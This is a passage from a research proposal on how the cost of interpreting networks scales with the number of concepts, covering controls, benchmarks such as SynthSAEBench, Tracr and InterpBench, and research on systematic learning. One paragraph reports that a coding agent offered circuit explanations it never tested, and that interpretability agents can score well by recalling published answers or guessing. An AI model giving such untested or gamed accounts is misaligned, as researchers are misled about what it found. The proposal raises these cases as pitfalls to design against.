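Model size is hard to keep constant. The dense networks can stay 2,048 neurons wide, but the modular ones need more parts as N grows, and the weight-sparse ones need more neurons to stay sparse. If the cost of understanding a concept stays flat in the modular networks, the cause might be their added parameters. The control is a second series of dense networks with as many parameters as the modular ones at each N. If the cost is flat in these networks too, modularity isn't the explanation.

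Each description contains only ten properties, so the average property must become rarer as N grows, which makes the effect of N hard to separate from the effect of rarity. The researchers can include 20 properties that appear in 1% of descriptions and have the same rules at every N. The frequency of the other properties falls from about 12% to 0.01% as N grows. The 20 fixed properties make up half of the 40 drawn from each network, and their β measures the effect of N without the effect of rarity.

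In the real world, dependencies may also grow with N, but the main data set keeps D at 4. In a second data set, each property could share rules with N/25 others, which is 4 at N = 100 and 400 at N = 10,000. If the cost in modular networks rises with N only on the second set, the increase comes from the subject matter.

Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability, since a network can reach a low average loss while ignoring rare properties. Each network should therefore also apply the rules for rare and common properties correctly at least 95% of the time. The same version of one agent should explain every network, because agents differ in both cost and accuracy. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the cheapest agent described more of the tasks correctly than the most expensive, which cost four times as much. People should see the networks in random order so that practice doesn't favour one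 size.

The hardest problem is an explanation that sounds right but is wrong. *Claude Code*, a general-purpose coding agent, explained 31 circuits for Khan and colleagues, and in 16 cases it never tested its explanation with an intervention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could score well by remembering published results or making informed guesses. Published explanations can also be wrong. Researchers had described one part of a model as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. The experiment uses random rules so that there are no published answers to remember, and it requires interventions, which expose most bad guesses.

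A successful intervention can still mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example with three neurons. The first distinguishes the inputs, but later layers don't use it. The second could change the output but is inactive on these inputs. The network uses the third to produce its output. Copying information from the first neuron into the second changes the output, although the network never copies it this way itself. The test should therefore also block the path that the explanation describes and check whether the property loses its effect.

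Some interventions should involve similar properties, such as fishing ports and container ports, because a vague label may fit both. Others should switch off several parts at once. In an arithmetic circuit that Khan and colleagues studied in Llama-3-8B, switching off one backup component alone had no visible effect. After they had switched off two stronger ones, switching off this one as well reduced accuracy from 41% to 12%.

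Two further controls test the procedure itself. First, a few networks should have random weights, and no explanation of these networks should pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that people can find a plausible story for almost any behaviour, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to fail. Second, another agent should work only from inputs and outputs, because Barez and colleagues report that some current tools for reading activations gave agents no clear advantage. If this agent predicts the outputs just as well at the same cost, the test is measuring how hard the rules are to learn instead of how hard the network is to read.

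### Existing materials

*SynthSAEBench* comes closest to supplying the data. Its standard version has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with uneven frequencies, correlations and hierarchies, and the generator can produce hundreds of thousands of features. Even in this simplified setting, the best autoencoder scored about 0.88 at detecting features, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the right answers. But a formula produces the activations and no network uses them, so there is no computation to trace. The features also have no names, so Chanin couldn't use them to test automatic labelling.

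Compiled networks have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what each part does. But Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the resulting weights are zero and that no features are in superposition. There are also few compiled networks. Thurnherr and Scheurer collected 121 programs for *TracrBench* (2024), partly by hand because GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right. Current models could probably write many more, but *Tracr* says it is unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

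The 86 networks in *InterpBench* have more realistic weights, but each does a single task and has too few features to show superposition. Khan and colleagues built their 84 circuits from this collection. Each circuit has at most ten components, and the agents were given those components at the start, so the figures leave out most of the work of finding a concept.

The hand-built networks of Hänni and colleagues compute in superposition, and the correct answers about them are known, so they could serve as a check on the dense networks. However, one general scheme explains every feature in them, which may not be true of a trained network. For the modular networks, *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides generated data for concept bottleneck models, with control over the concepts and label quality. The paper uses the data to study decision support and automation,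 which doesn't require recording how long a reader needs to understand a concept.

### How much data a systematic learner needs

Research on systematic learning has a similar test that needs no explainer. A systematic learner can recombine what it knows, so if it understands "the octopus ate the fish", it also understands "the fish ate the octopus". Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) write in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that the training data such a learner needs should grow linearly with the number of concepts, while the data other learners need should grow exponentially if concepts can combine freely. Going from ten to twenty yes-or-no properties would double the data for a learner that treats each property separately and multiply it by about a thousand for one that memorises combinations.

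Linear growth is possible in principle. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks made of several steps. With five steps and ten options for each, its theorem implies that 86 randomly chosen training tasks can be enough to learn all 100,000, given enough examples of each. In the paper's experiments, transformers generalised to new tasks when they wrote out the intermediate steps, but hardly at all when they didn't. Even with the steps written out, they could fail if the training tasks were badly chosen, including when the training set contained nearly all the tasks.

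The image-generator experiments in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) test at most three properties that differ from the training examples. They are therefore limited evidence that training time grows exponentially with the number of differing properties, which is the finding Vegner and colleagues cite the paper for. The paper's own simple model predicts logarithmic growth. If a network has a 1% chance of learning each ability at every step, it needs about 230 steps for a 90% chance of having learned one ability, 454 for all of ten abilities and 683 for all of a hundred.

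*Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) found that a small language model needed roughly ten times as many examples to learn a combined task as to learn all its sub-tasks separately. This is evidence that the model reused little of what it had learned, but the experiment didn't vary the number of concepts.

Variety in the data is a confounder. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that image models needed more varied combinations of concepts, not just more images, to generalise. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) found that generalisation depended on how evenly the training data covered the component parts of its examples, regardless of the number of different examples. A test that adds concepts should therefore keep the variety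 of their combinations comparable.

The main limitation is that this test measures how many examples a network needs, which may have little to do with how much work a reader needs to do to understand it. Vegner and colleagues stress that systematic behaviour doesn't prove systematic representations, so a network could learn efficiently and still be hard to read. But the measurement would be easy to add to the 60 networks, and it could help explain any rise in the work needed to understand a concept. If a dense network has memorised combinations, it has no single rule for "has a port" that an agent could find, and explanations would take more work even without interference between features.
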